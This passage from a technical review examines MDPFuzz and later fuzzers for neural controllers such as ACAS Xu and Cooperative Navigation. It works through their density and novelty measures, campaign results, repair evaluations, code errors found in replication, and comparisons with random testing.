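G_2 &\leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,G_2 + \gamma\, w\,x x^{\top}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The new centre is $G_1/G_0$, and the new spread is $G_2/G_0$ minus the square of the centre. The mixture for pairs works the same way, with two consecutive states joined into one longer list of numbers. Pang and colleagues set the update weight $\gamma$ to 0.01.

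For example, suppose there is one component in one dimension, with centre 10 and variance 4, and a state with the value 20 arrives. If we take $w$ as 1 for simplicity, the centre moves to 10.1 and the variance grows to 4.95. The density at 20 is still tiny but twelve times higher than before, so another run through the same place will look less unusual.

The program makes this update only when the density of a run is below the threshold $\tau$, which Pang and colleagues also set to 0.01. The published algorithm updates once for every state, so a new run of 100 states reduces the weight of the older averages to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of what it was. After five such runs, less than 1% is left. The mixtures would then describe mainly the last few unusual runs, and a kind of run that MDPFuzz tested hours ago could count as new again. Mazouni and colleagues discovered that the actual code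 uses only a small part of each run for the update, so the older averages lose weight more slowly.

### An example with three seeds

Suppose the corpus contains three ACAS Xu seeds, with made-up rewards and with the size of each change measured on a common scale.

| Seed | Reward | Reward after a small change | Size of the change | Sensitivity | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 29 | 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
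| B | 25 | 31 | 0.5 | 12 | 60% |
| C | 28 | 22 | 1.0 | 6 | 30% |

The reward changed by 6 for both B and C, but the change in the initial state was twice as large for C, so its sensitivity is half as high. The reward improved for B, but this doesn't affect the sensitivity because the formula uses only the size of the change in reward.

MDPFuzz will most likely pick B. Suppose it does, and moves the intruder slightly to make a mutant, D. If the aircraft collide, MDPFuzz adds D to the list of failures. If they don't and the reward is 24, it adds D to the corpus because 24 is lower than the 25 that B scored.

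With a reward of 26, D can enter the corpus only if its run was new. Pang and colleagues illustrate this case with a run whose density is 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the mutant enters the corpus and the program updates both mixtures. After the update, the same run has a density of 0.048. A similar run will now also score about 0.048, so its initial state will enter the corpus only if the run lowers the reward.

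Finally, MDPFuzz estimates the sensitivity of D with another run. If the result is 20, the four sensitivities add up to 40, and the chances of selection become 5% for A, 30% for B, 15% for C and 50% for D, the state that the search discovered one step earlier.

### The twelve-hour campaigns

Pang and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks, the Cooperative Navigation team, two driving policies in CARLA and a walking robot. For each controller, they sampled initial states for two hours to build the corpus, then fuzzed for twelve hours, and repeated this three times.

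| Controller | Mutants, average per campaign | Failures, average per campaign | Failures per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 161,500 | 135.7 | about 1 in 1,190 |
| Cooperative Navigation | about 531,200 | 80.7 | about 1 in 6,600 |

The Cooperative Navigation total includes the many tests that a programming error cut short, so the failure rate among the unaffected tests may be quite different.

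Neither ratio is an operational failure rate, the share of runs in actual use that would end in a collision. That rate depends on how often each initial state occurs:

$$F = \int p(s)\, f(s)\, ds,$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of initial states in use and $f(s)$ is 1 if the controller fails from $s$ and 0 if it does not. MDPFuzz draws its mutants from a different distribution, which depends on the corpus and changes as the corpus grows. Suppose that all the failures of a network lie in a region that only one in a million real encounters enters. A fuzzer that spends one test in 1,190 there, and fails each time, reports 1 in 1,190. The operational rate is one in a million.

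Selecting for sensitivity and low reward should bring the search closer to failures, but selecting for novelty can bias it toward strange, harmless encounters. The mutants are also not independent. Ten failures that descend from one seed may all reveal the same weakness, so a count of 135.7 failures does not mean there are that many separate faults. Because the search budget is set in hours, a faster computer would have found more failures.

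The ratios also don't show how much the guidance helped. Pang and colleagues could have measured that by testing initial states drawn independently at random in their own simulator, but they did not.

### Fuzzing without the density

Pang and colleagues tested whether the density was useful. They ran MDPFuzz from the same initial corpus but kept a mutant only if its reward was lower than its parent's. This version found fewer failures than the full one for every controller.

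In ACAS Xu, the two versions performed about equally well for the first four hours. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of inputs and the many initial states in which the aircraft will collide unless one of them turns. After that, the version without the density found almost nothing, ran out of seeds and stopped. The full version found 37 more failures in the remaining eight hours.

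By subtraction, the full version found about 99 of its failures in the first four hours, or about 25 an hour. The rate then fell to fewer than five an hour. Even with the density, it found most of its failures early, when the density made little difference.

The 37 later failures are also hard to interpret because the other version had run out of seeds and stopped. The published algorithm never removes a seed, so its corpus cannot run empty, and the program must have differed from the description on this point. A fuzzer that runs out of seeds could also draw new ones at random and continue. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the density led MDPFuzz to better initial states or only kept it from running out of them. Mazouni and colleagues later found errors in the code, which is another reason for caution.

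As further evidence that the density estimate helps, Pang and colleagues plotted the mixtures that each version had learned for a CARLA driver. The full version covered a larger area. This is nearly guaranteed by the method, since the full version keeps runs because they fall outside the area its mixtures cover. The plot supports the claim that MDPFuzz reaches a wider range of states, but those states may not include a wider range of failures.

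### Detecting a failure from the network's activations

Pang and colleagues also recorded the networks' neuron activations in runs with collisions, ordinary runs and runs from randomly mutated states. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that displays high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar items lie close together. For all the controllers, the runs with collisions occupied separate areas of the plot, while the runs from randomly mutated states mostly mixed with the ordinary runs.

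Pang and colleagues conclude that MDPFuzz triggers abnormal internal logic more efficiently than random mutation, but the maps don't isolate the effect of the search method. One group contains only runs that collided, and the random mutants presumably include few such runs. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect whether the runs collided rather than which search method produced them.

Pang and colleagues then built a detector to warn of abnormal behaviour while a controller is running. It clusters activations and raises an alarm when a new one is too far from the normal ones. They used 6,000 activations, half of them from failures that MDPFuzz had found, and set aside a random 20% for testing. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.78 for every controller. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal activation a higher alarm score than a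 randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

An AUC of 0.78 is better than chance but not good enough for use in a cockpit. If the alarm scores of normal and abnormal activations follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC that catches about 71% of abnormal activations also raises a false alarm for 29% of normal ones. Half of the test activations were abnormal, but almost none would be in flight, so nearly all alarms there would be false.

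The random split may also have made the test too easy. For ACAS Xu, the 3,000 abnormal activations came from about 136 colliding runs, an average of 22 per run. Unless Pang and colleagues kept all the activations from each run together, most runs in the test data also contributed to the clusters, and neighbouring moments in a run look much alike. A stricter test would hold back entire runs, or better, runs that descend from different seeds. It would also measure how early the alarm comes, because an alarm is of little use once a collision is unavoidable, and in the last seconds before a collision the distance between the aircraft is already an adequate warning.

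Kang and colleagues later obtained much higher figures for the walking robot BipedalWalker. They gave a classifier the robot's observations and actions over 25 steps instead of activations. After training on failures from an updated MDPFuzz, the classifier was 100% accurate when the test failures came from the same fuzzer and 94–100% accurate when they came from other test generators, so what it had learned was not specific to one fuzzer. But the failure examples were always the last 25 steps before a fall, while the normal examples came from random points in successful runs. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising a robot that is already falling.

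### Repairing the ACAS Xu networks

Pang and colleagues also used the failures to retrain the ACAS Xu networks. They continued training the networks on the 13,600 frames they had labelled by hand, and added an equal number from randomly sampled runs to preserve the networks' existing performance.

Pang and colleagues then fuzzed the repaired networks for another twelve hours with the same settings. MDPFuzz found 29 failures, 79% fewer than the 139 it had found before the repair. On 3,000 randomly selected initial states that had not led to a collision, the average total reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after. They conclude that the repair made the networks more robust without reducing their performance in normal situations.

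The second campaign generated new mutants, so the large drop in failures from 139 to 29 is good evidence that the retraining did more than fix the individual encounters in the training data. The remaining failures show that the repair was incomplete.

However, MDPFuzz supplied both the retraining data and the test. It selects certain kinds of initial states more often than others, so retraining on the failures it finds improves the networks mostly for those kinds. If the repair creates a fault in a region that MDPFuzz rarely visits, the second campaign will probably miss it. The second campaign may also find fewer failures simply because the repair changed the rewards that guide the search. He et al. evaluated repairs with CureFuzz in the same way, re-running it on the repaired models and finding 73% fewer faults, so their result has the same limitation.

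Kang and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. They repaired the BipedalWalker policy several times, each time with failures from a different test generator, then tested each repaired policy with all the generators. QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs early if they resemble previous ones. The table shows how the number of failures changed after each repair.

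| Source of the failures used for repair | Same generator | MDPFuzz | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −19.5% | −10.7% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +30.7% | +15.1% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +26.1% | +47.8% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −6.7% | −17.5% |

The QDFuzz repair was the best of all when judged by its own generator, but random testing and MDPFuzz both found more failures after it than before. The MDPFuzz repair held up better. Four of the five other generators found fewer failures after it, though the drop for CureFuzz was under 1%, and the fifth, SeqDivFuzz, found 105, up from 85. This is mildly reassuring about the ACAS Xu repair, but Kang and colleagues used a different controller and trained it differently, replaying failures to a reinforcement learner, whereas Pang and colleagues supplied the correct advisories by hand.

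The average reward on 3,000 ordinary states can reveal broad damage, such as networks that now turn away from everything, but it could easily miss rare new collisions. If the repair had introduced a fault that affects one ordinary state in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would miss it about 74% of the time. Even if the sample contained such a collision, small improvements in other runs could hide it in the average.

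Counting the runs that changed from success to failure would be more informative. Kang and colleagues did this on 1,000 held-out random configurations. The original walking policy failed on 16. After they repaired it using the failures MDPFuzz had found, it failed on 13, including nine that the original policy had handled without falling.

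## Later test generators run on the same controllers

MDPFuzz spends much of its running time choosing seeds and updating the density. He and colleagues measured about 0.23 seconds per ACAS Xu test for these two steps, and a whole test in Pang and colleagues' work took only about 0.27 seconds. Many of the failures MDPFuzz found were also close copies of each other. Researchers have since built several other test generators to find more failures, or more varied ones, and have run most of them on one or both of the same controllers.

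### CureFuzz and prediction error

CureFuzz, the tool by He and colleagues, replaces the Gaussian mixtures with two small neural networks of the same structure. The target network $T$ gets random weights that never change. The predictor $P$ learns during the campaign to reproduce the target's output. The novelty of a state $s$ is the predictor's error,

$$n(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2,$$

and the novelty of a run is the average over all its states.

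The target's output is arbitrary, but it is useful because the predictor can learn to match it only by training on the same state or similar ones. Suppose the target returns (0.4, −0.2) for some encounter and the predictor returns (0.1, 0.2). The error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After training on many similar encounters, the predictor might return (0.38, −0.17), reducing the error to 0.0013. CureFuzz treats such encounters as familiar.

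He and colleagues took this idea from random network distillation, a technique that rewards reinforcement learners for reaching unfamiliar states. Their algorithm scores only states the run has already reached. It doesn't predict what will happen next in the environment, though they sometimes describe it that way.

The calculation takes about 0.005 seconds per ACAS Xu test, regardless of the size of the corpus. But a low prediction error doesn't prove that a state is familiar, because the predictor may generalise well to states that no run has visited.

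### Choosing a seed

MDPFuzz picks seeds by sensitivity alone. CureFuzz gives each seed an energy that combines three quantities, and picks seeds with a probability proportional to it:

$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d.$$

Here $r$ is the total reward of the run, $i$ is its novelty, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are scaling factors. To find $d$, CureFuzz changes the initial state slightly, runs the controller again and measures the distance between the two final states. He et al. call $d$ "robustness", although a high value means a small change had a large effect.

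The formula is sensitive to the scale of the rewards. The table shows three made-up ACAS Xu seeds, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = \gamma = 1$.

| Seed | Reward | Novelty | Distance between final states | Energy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 25% |
| B | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 26% |
| C | 30 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.27 | 49% |

Seed B is barely more likely to be selected than seed A, even though its much lower reward should make it a better place to look for collisions. When rewards are positive, the first term is always below 1 and the second is at least 1.

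Rewards are negative in Cooperative Navigation, so the same factors would have the opposite effect. The first term is 4.5 for a run with a reward of −15 and about 3.3 million for one with −150, so a single very bad run would be picked almost every time. He and colleagues don't report the factors' values in their paper, so readers can't tell how much novelty influenced the choice of seeds for either controller.

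The rest of the loop resembles MDPFuzz, with the novelty score in place of the density.

### A diffusion model that proposes initial states

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, generate initial states with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns by undoing noise. Training starts from a valid example $x_0$, which in Cooperative Navigation would be a list of twelve numbers, and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

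$$x_k = \sqrt{a_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_k}\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $a_k$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k$ grows, so the example gradually disappears. The network learns to estimate the noise in $x_k$. To generate a new state, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in small steps.

According to Li and colleagues, this makes the test cases realistic and valid. That helps in a driving simulator, where a car has to start on a road. It probably matters less for ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation, where keeping each number within a fixed range already rules out most invalid states.

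A model that only imitated ordinary initial states would rarely produce a failure, so Li and colleagues also reward it for proposing states whose runs end differently from earlier ones. The program runs the controller from the proposed states, compares the final states with those of earlier runs, and adjusts the model to favour proposals that led to new final states. Because a run stops at a collision, its final state differs from those of normal runs, and the reward leads the model to propose more states that end in collisions.

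He et al. object that this ignores everything before the final state. An ownship that passed an intruder at 600 ft and one that passed it at 20,000 ft may end up in similar positions a minute later, even though only the first came close to a failure.

### Five campaigns with each tool

He et al. compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and the generative method, using the code that the other two teams released. They repeated each twelve-hour campaign five times. The table gives the average number of failures with a 95% margin of error.

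| Controller | MDPFuzz | Generative method | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 183 ± 15.9 | 138 ± 27.9 | 268 ± 26.8 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 52.4 ± 8.8 | 185.4 ± 36.6 | 85 ± 7.3 |

CureFuzz found 46% more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu and 62% more in Cooperative Navigation. The margins of error don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. Li and colleagues' generative method came last in ACAS Xu and first by a wide margin in Cooperative Navigation. They had reported that it found more diverse and influential failures than earlier tools, but the ACAS Xu result doesn't support this.

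Pang and colleagues had found an average of 136 failures in ACAS Xu and 81 in Cooperative Navigation with MDPFuzz. Using the same tool, He and colleagues found about a third more in ACAS Xu and about a third fewer in Cooperative Navigation. Failure counts therefore differed almost as much between laboratories as between tools.

To explain the generative method's success in Cooperative Navigation, He and colleagues plotted where the agents started in the failed runs. Each coordinate can range from −1 to 1. The generative method's failures clustered at the edges of this range, while those of CureFuzz were more spread out. Agents near opposite edges have farther to travel, which may give them more chances to cross paths. Or the model may often propose values outside the range, with the program moving them back to the edge. He and colleagues don't test either explanation. They suggest combining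 the generative method with CureFuzz because the two search different areas.

Speed probably accounts for part of CureFuzz's lead. If an ACAS Xu test took 0.27 seconds with MDPFuzz, and MDPFuzz's own calculations took 0.23 seconds of that, the same test would take about 0.04 seconds with CureFuzz. Twelve hours would then allow roughly a million tests instead of 160,000. The estimate is rough because the timings come from different computers and He and colleagues don't report the number of tests. If it is roughly right, CureFuzz ran about six times as many tests to find 46% more failures. It would still be the better tool for a fixed number of hours, but because of its speed rather than its choice of tests.

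He and colleagues have evidence that the choice of tests matters. When they removed the novelty measure from CureFuzz, it found only 46 failures in ACAS Xu and 28.8 in Cooperative Navigation. However, this reduced version did much worse than MDPFuzz, so it is a weak baseline. They did not include random testing in the comparison.

### Counting distinct failures by grid cell

Many failures may come from the same weakness, so He and colleagues also count distinct failures. They divide the range of each number in the initial state into 5, 10 or 100 equal intervals, called bins, which cuts the space of initial states into a grid. They count all failures in the same cell as one.

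The table shows the average number of cells that contained a failure, rounded to whole numbers.

| Controller and tool | All failures | Cells, 5 bins | Cells, 10 bins | Cells, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz | 183 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| ACAS Xu, generative method | 138 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu, CureFuzz | 268 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperative Navigation, MDPFuzz | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Cooperative Navigation, generative method | 185 | 105 | 156 | 185 |
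| Cooperative Navigation, CureFuzz | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |

On ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz's 183 failures fall into nine cells of the grid, an average of about twenty per cell. With 100 bins, a speed that can range from 0 to 1,100 ft/s varies by at most 11 ft/s within a cell, and the other values also vary by at most 1% of their ranges. The failures within a cell are therefore nearly the same encounter.

The count also stays at nine when the grid becomes finer. Mazouni and Gotlieb count four numbers in an ACAS Xu initial state, so going from 10 to 100 bins for each number splits every cell into 10,000 smaller ones. Failures scattered across the larger cells would now occupy many more cells, so they must lie in a few tight clusters. This is what one would expect if MDPFuzz kept mutating the same seeds on the edge of a dangerous region.

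CureFuzz found failures in 17 cells, almost twice as many as MDPFuzz. This is better evidence of a wider search than its total number of failures, although 17 cells is still few for twelve hours of testing.

Cells correspond only roughly to faults. Two mirror-image encounters, with the intruder on the left in one and on the right in the other, lie in different cells but may reveal the same weakness. Kang and colleagues instead group failures by how the run unfolded. In the few walking-robot falls they examined, this grouping separated forward falls from backward falls, which is closer to what an engineer would call separate faults.

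### Why the grid fails in twelve dimensions

In Cooperative Navigation, nearly every failure has a cell to itself when each number has 100 bins. This might look like great variety, but it follows from the size of the grid. Twelve numbers with 100 bins each give

$$100^{12} = 10^{24}$$

cells. Two initial states share a cell only if all twelve numbers nearly agree. Even at five bins per number there are 244 million cells, and 185 states drawn at random would almost never share one. The generative method's 185 failures fall into 105 cells at that resolution, which is a clear sign of clustering. At 100 bins this sign has disappeared.

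The same problem affects state coverage, the share of all cells that a campaign has visited. He and colleagues report a coverage of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for MDPFuzz in Cooperative Navigation. Pang and colleagues' campaigns averaged 531,200 tests. If each of those tests had started in a different cell, the coverage would be

$$\frac{531{,}200}{10^{24}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-19}.$$

The two figures agree, so coverage at this resolution is probably little more than the number of tests divided by a constant. This is an inference, because He and colleagues don't publish the number of tests in their own campaigns. If it is correct, multiplying their coverage figures by that constant gives the approximate number of tests.

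| | MDPFuzz | Generative method | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage, 100 bins | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Cells visited | 500,000 | 70,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 52.4 | 185.4 | 85 |
| Cells visited per failure | 9,500 | 380 | 12,000 |

CureFuzz's coverage is twice that of MDPFuzz, but apparently only because it ran about twice as many tests. Per test, it was no better at finding failures. The generative method had by far the highest yield. It also visited the fewest cells, as expected given He and colleagues' remark that it retrains its model in every iteration. The margins of error are wide, especially for CureFuzz, and a tool that often returned to the same cells would have run more tests than the table suggests.

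Without the novelty measure, CureFuzz's coverage in Cooperative Navigation was 1 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 100,000 cells, a tenth of what the full version visited. Removing a calculation should not make a program slower, so the reduced version either stopped early or repeatedly tested almost the same initial states. Like the density in MDPFuzz, the novelty measure may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the search from getting stuck.

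Coverage is more useful in ACAS Xu. With 100 bins per dimension, He and colleagues report coverage of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for MDPFuzz and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for CureFuzz. The MDPFuzz figure corresponds to 200 cells if four numbers describe an initial state, or 20,000 if the grid uses the networks' five inputs. Both counts are far below the likely number of tests, so many tests shared a cell, and higher coverage means a wider search.

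### A possible inherited error

The error in the starting states of Pang and colleagues' Cooperative Navigation code may also have affected later results, because He and colleagues used this code for the MDPFuzz campaigns and reused its mutation routine in CureFuzz. They built their own program on Pang and colleagues' repository and released it as soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*.

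It is unclear whether CureFuzz inherited the error. He et al. write that the agents always start at rest, but the program may not have done what they intended. The coverage figures imply about 500,000 tests for the MDPFuzz campaigns, close to the 531,200 of the faulty version, whereas Mazouni and Gotlieb's corrected version completed fewer than half as many in the same time. This suggests that the MDPFuzz campaigns had the error, though a faster computer could also explain the number. Until this is resolved, the Cooperative Navigation results for MDPFuzz and CureFuzz deserve less trust than those for ACAS Xu.

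### Repairs

He and colleagues repaired only the ACAS Xu networks. They retrained in the same way as Pang and colleagues, using the CureFuzz campaign with the median number of failures out of five. CureFuzz then found 55 failures in four grid cells.

The reported 73% reduction doesn't match the paper's other figures. A drop from the average of 268 failures to 55 is a 79% reduction. A 73% reduction would mean that the median campaign had found about 204 failures, which is unlikely given an average of 268 and a margin of 27. By either figure, the repair removed most of the failures that CureFuzz could find, and the drop from an average of 17 cells to four suggests that it removed whole clusters of them.

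Li and colleagues also used the failures they found to repair the models, and report a larger gain in robustness than with the baseline method. Their summary describes the gain only for "the evaluated models", which included an aircraft collision-avoidance controller, and gives no figure or result for a specific controller.

### Stopping a run early

The tools described so far simulate every run to the end, even if it soon looks like earlier ones. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, abandons such runs. Kang and colleagues describe how it works. While a run is in progress, its states so far are compared with a sample of reference runs, the "golden sequences", by a Siamese network, which processes two inputs with the same weights and measures how far apart the results are. The comparisons count as votes on whether the run is different enough to continue.

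If SeqDivFuzz stops 60% of runs halfway, the average run takes 70% of the usual time, and the tester can start 43% more runs in the same total time. The tester then finds more failures only if the stopped runs would have contained less than 30% of them. The risk of stopping runs that would have failed is considerable in ACAS Xu, where two encounters may look almost the same for the first twenty seconds, until the network turns the right way in one and the wrong way in the other.

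The comparison also takes time. In a simulator as fast as the one for ACAS Xu, checking whether to stop may take longer than finishing the run. Early stopping can save more time in CARLA, where each step is slow. Even on BipedalWalker, Kang and colleagues found that SeqDivFuzz generated only 7,413 tests in twelve hours, compared with about 445,000 for random testing.

In *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a later tool, IIFuzzing, to predict directly which runs will not end in a failure and to stop them. A run that resembles earlier ones can therefore continue if it seems dangerous. In four test set-ups, IIFuzzing found between 16.7% and 54.5% more failures than the latest competing fuzzer in the same time. Cooperative Navigation was probably one of the four, since Wu and colleagues cite the paper that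 introduced its training method alongside those behind CARLA and the BipedalWalker controller.

### Asking a language model

*Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu et al., 2024) uses a large language model to generate the tests. The program describes the task in a prompt, runs the controller from the initial states the model generates, and feeds the results back to improve the next ones. Language models are poor at fine numerical adjustments, so the method also searches on several scales, from large changes to small ones.

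The idea is that a language model can use general knowledge from its training to infer that two aircraft on crossing courses are more dangerous than two flying apart, whereas MDPFuzz relies on trial and error.

In 3,000 tests of ACAS Xu, the method found 150 failures and MDPFuzz found 56. In 2,000 tests of Cooperative Navigation, the method found 180 and MDPFuzz found 111, but here Xu and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if the agents missed a landmark. Because of this stricter oracle, the 180 failures are not comparable with the 185 that He and colleagues reported for the generative method.

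Xu and colleagues compare the tools after an equal number of tests, which favours a slow generator. In ACAS Xu, the language model found 2.7 times as many failures per test as MDPFuzz. If MDPFuzz can run more than 2.7 tests in the time the language model takes for one, it would find more failures in the same time, provided its failure rate held steady. That seems likely for simulators as fast as these two. In a simulator where each run takes minutes, querying the language model would add little to the total time, so its higher failure rate per test would matter more.

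### Searching for variety directly

Quality-diversity search is a form of evolutionary search that looks for runs that are varied as well as dangerous. It keeps an archive divided by behaviour, for example by which way the ownship turned and how late. Each compartment holds only the most dangerous run of its kind, so repeated copies of one collision don't fill the archive.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach for testing policies. A follow-up, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026), reports that it made the faults more diverse without significantly reducing how many the search found. The summary doesn't name the three environments used, and the result may not carry over to ACAS Xu or Cooperative Navigation. The tester also has to decide which behaviours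 count as different. The follow-up derives a general description of behaviour from repeated runs with randomness, so that the tester doesn't need to know the task.

By contrast, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran *DiCriTest* on both controllers. Like He and colleagues, they divide the initial states into grid cells, but they use the grid to guide the search. For each cell, the program records the number of tests and the share that failed. As long as recent tests produce enough failures, it makes small changes to sensitive seeds, much like MDPFuzz. When their failure rate drops below a threshold, it moves to an untested cell. With probability $\alpha$ it picks one next to a cell with a high failure rate, and otherwise any untested cell.

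With the same number of tests, DiCriTest found 22% more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu and 31% more in Cooperative Navigation. Chu and colleagues emphasise an average gain of 56%, but that average covers five controllers and is raised considerably by a 183% gain for one CARLA driving controller.

The ACAS Xu result depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, DiCriTest found 973 failures in 100,000 tests, a 22% gain over MDPFuzz, which implies that MDPFuzz found about 800. With $\alpha$ at 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, DiCriTest found between 585 and 752, fewer than MDPFuzz. Chu and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ on the same controller they used for the comparison, so the 22% gain is probably more than a tester could expect on a new controller.

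Their grid also shows that guided testing can find more failures but less variety. Random testing found about 360 failures in ACAS Xu, spread over 303 cells, while MDPFuzz's 800 occupied 98 cells and DiCriTest's 973 occupied 135. An engineer looking for different ways the networks fail would have learned more from the random tests.

MDPFuzz serves as the baseline in all these comparisons, yet its own results on ACAS Xu vary enormously.

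| Study | Tests | MDPFuzz failures | Failures per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 161,500 | 136 | 1 in 1,190 |
| Chu and colleagues | 100,000 | about 800 | 1 in 125 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3,000 | 56 | 1 in 54 |

Part of the gap comes from campaign length, because MDPFuzz finds most of its failures early, but even in Pang and colleagues' first four hours the rate was only about 1 in 540. The teams probably also drew their initial states from different ranges or used different collision distances. Chu and colleagues count more than collisions, treating a run as critical if the controller fails its task or exceeds the permitted number of attempts. In Cooperative Navigation, they set the threshold for moving to new cells at 13 failures per 100 tests, which would make no sense if only collisions counted, since Pang and colleagues found one in 6,600.

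## Replications and comparisons with random testing

Most later tools used MDPFuzz as their baseline, and some reused its code, so an error in that code can affect several sets of results. Mazouni and Gotlieb reviewed the code, repeated the original campaigns with and without corrections, and then reimplemented the fuzzer from its published description. They also compared it with random testing, which Pang and colleagues had not done.

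### Errors in the original code

The Cooperative Navigation code contained two serious errors. When it added an initial state to the corpus, it stored a reference to the simulator's state instead of a copy. A reference only records where the numbers are in memory, and the simulator overwrites those numbers at every step, so by the end of the run the corpus entry had become the run's final state.

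The other error affected the sensitivity estimates. While building the corpus, the program calculated the slightly changed initial state but never passed it to the simulator. If the corpus had held true initial states, the program would have run the same test twice and given every seed a sensitivity of zero, leaving MDPFuzz no basis for picking any of them.

The code also departed from the published method in its settings.

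| | Components per mixture | Threshold $\tau$ | Update weight $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Code for ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code for Cooperative Navigation | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The mixture for Cooperative Navigation has one component, so it is a single bell-shaped distribution. Pang and colleagues told Mazouni and Gotlieb by email that they had used the published values in their campaigns and changed the code later for testing and debugging.

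The density formula was different too. The published formula multiplies the ratios $p(s_{i-1}, s_i)/p(s_{i-1})$ along the run. The code replaced each ratio with

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(s_{i-1}, s_i)}{p(s_{i-1})}\right),$$

apparently to keep the result between 0 and 1, like a probability. But a density can exceed 1, and cutting off the high ratios means that the product can only fall. Suppose the ratios of a run alternate between 2 and 0.5. The published formula gives a value near 1, well above the threshold for "new". The code gives about $10^{-15}$, so it treats the run as extremely unusual. If real ratios fluctuate in this way, the program will keep almost every run.

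Finally, the released code included the baseline only for BipedalWalker. This baseline is the unguided version of MDPFuzz, which uses reward and sensitivity but is not guided by density. The program still calculated the density and then ignored the result, so the baseline spent time on a calculation it should have skipped.

### Repeating the campaigns

Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the published settings, added the unguided version for all four environments and ran every campaign three times. They kept the original time limit of twelve hours, except in CARLA, where they doubled it.

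With the errors fixed, the unguided version found more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu, Cooperative Navigation and BipedalWalker. MDPFuzz found more only in CARLA. In the other environments, the unguided version needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve.

In Cooperative Navigation, MDPFuzz performed better only when the code still contained an error. Mazouni and Gotlieb take this as a sign that the errors were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. If so, the published benefit of the density in this environment probably came from faulty code.

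They found no comparable error in the ACAS Xu code, yet the ACAS Xu result also reversed. They suspect that Pang and colleagues tested the unguided version by disabling only the line that keeps unusual runs, as Pang's group had suggested in an email. The unguided version would then have spent as long calculating densities as MDPFuzz. This would explain why it had no speed advantage in the original study, but not why it found fewer failures.

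### Equal numbers of tests

When a testing campaign's length is set in hours, its results depend on both how fast a tool runs tests and how well it chooses them. Mazouni and Gotlieb therefore gave each method 5,000 tests when they evaluated their new implementation, which followed the published algorithm without the changes in the original code. They also added random testing and three environments: Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole; Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land safely; and Taxi, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. They ran each method five times in each environment except CARLA, where they ran it three times.

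The unguided version found 175% more failures than MDPFuzz in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. MDPFuzz did not beat it in any environment. Calculating the density also more than doubled the total running time everywhere except in CARLA, where a single test takes longer than the calculation.

The figure of 175% is imprecise because the unguided version's results in ACAS Xu varied widely between runs. The budget of 5,000 tests was also small, covering only the first 3% of an average ACAS Xu campaign by Pang and colleagues (about 161,500 tests). The density is supposed to help later, when the search has used up its obvious leads. But the repeated twelve-hour campaigns covered that later period, and the unguided version still won in ACAS Xu. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence against the density for ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation. The evidence for CARLA is mixed, since MDPFuzz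 won there with the original code and lost with the new implementation.

Bad settings are an unlikely explanation. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds, from 0.01 to 1, and twenty combinations of the number of components and the update weight. None was best across the environments, and most performed about equally well.

Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven environments, including ACAS Xu and Cooperative Navigation. Reward and sensitivity therefore seem to guide the search towards failures in these two controllers, but the density does not.

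The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods found about the same number. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the lander from four million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% failed, many of them close together in one corner. They had expected fuzzers to exploit such a cluster. The fuzzers may have failed to do so because neither adds failing mutants to its corpus, so neither can search outward from a known failure.

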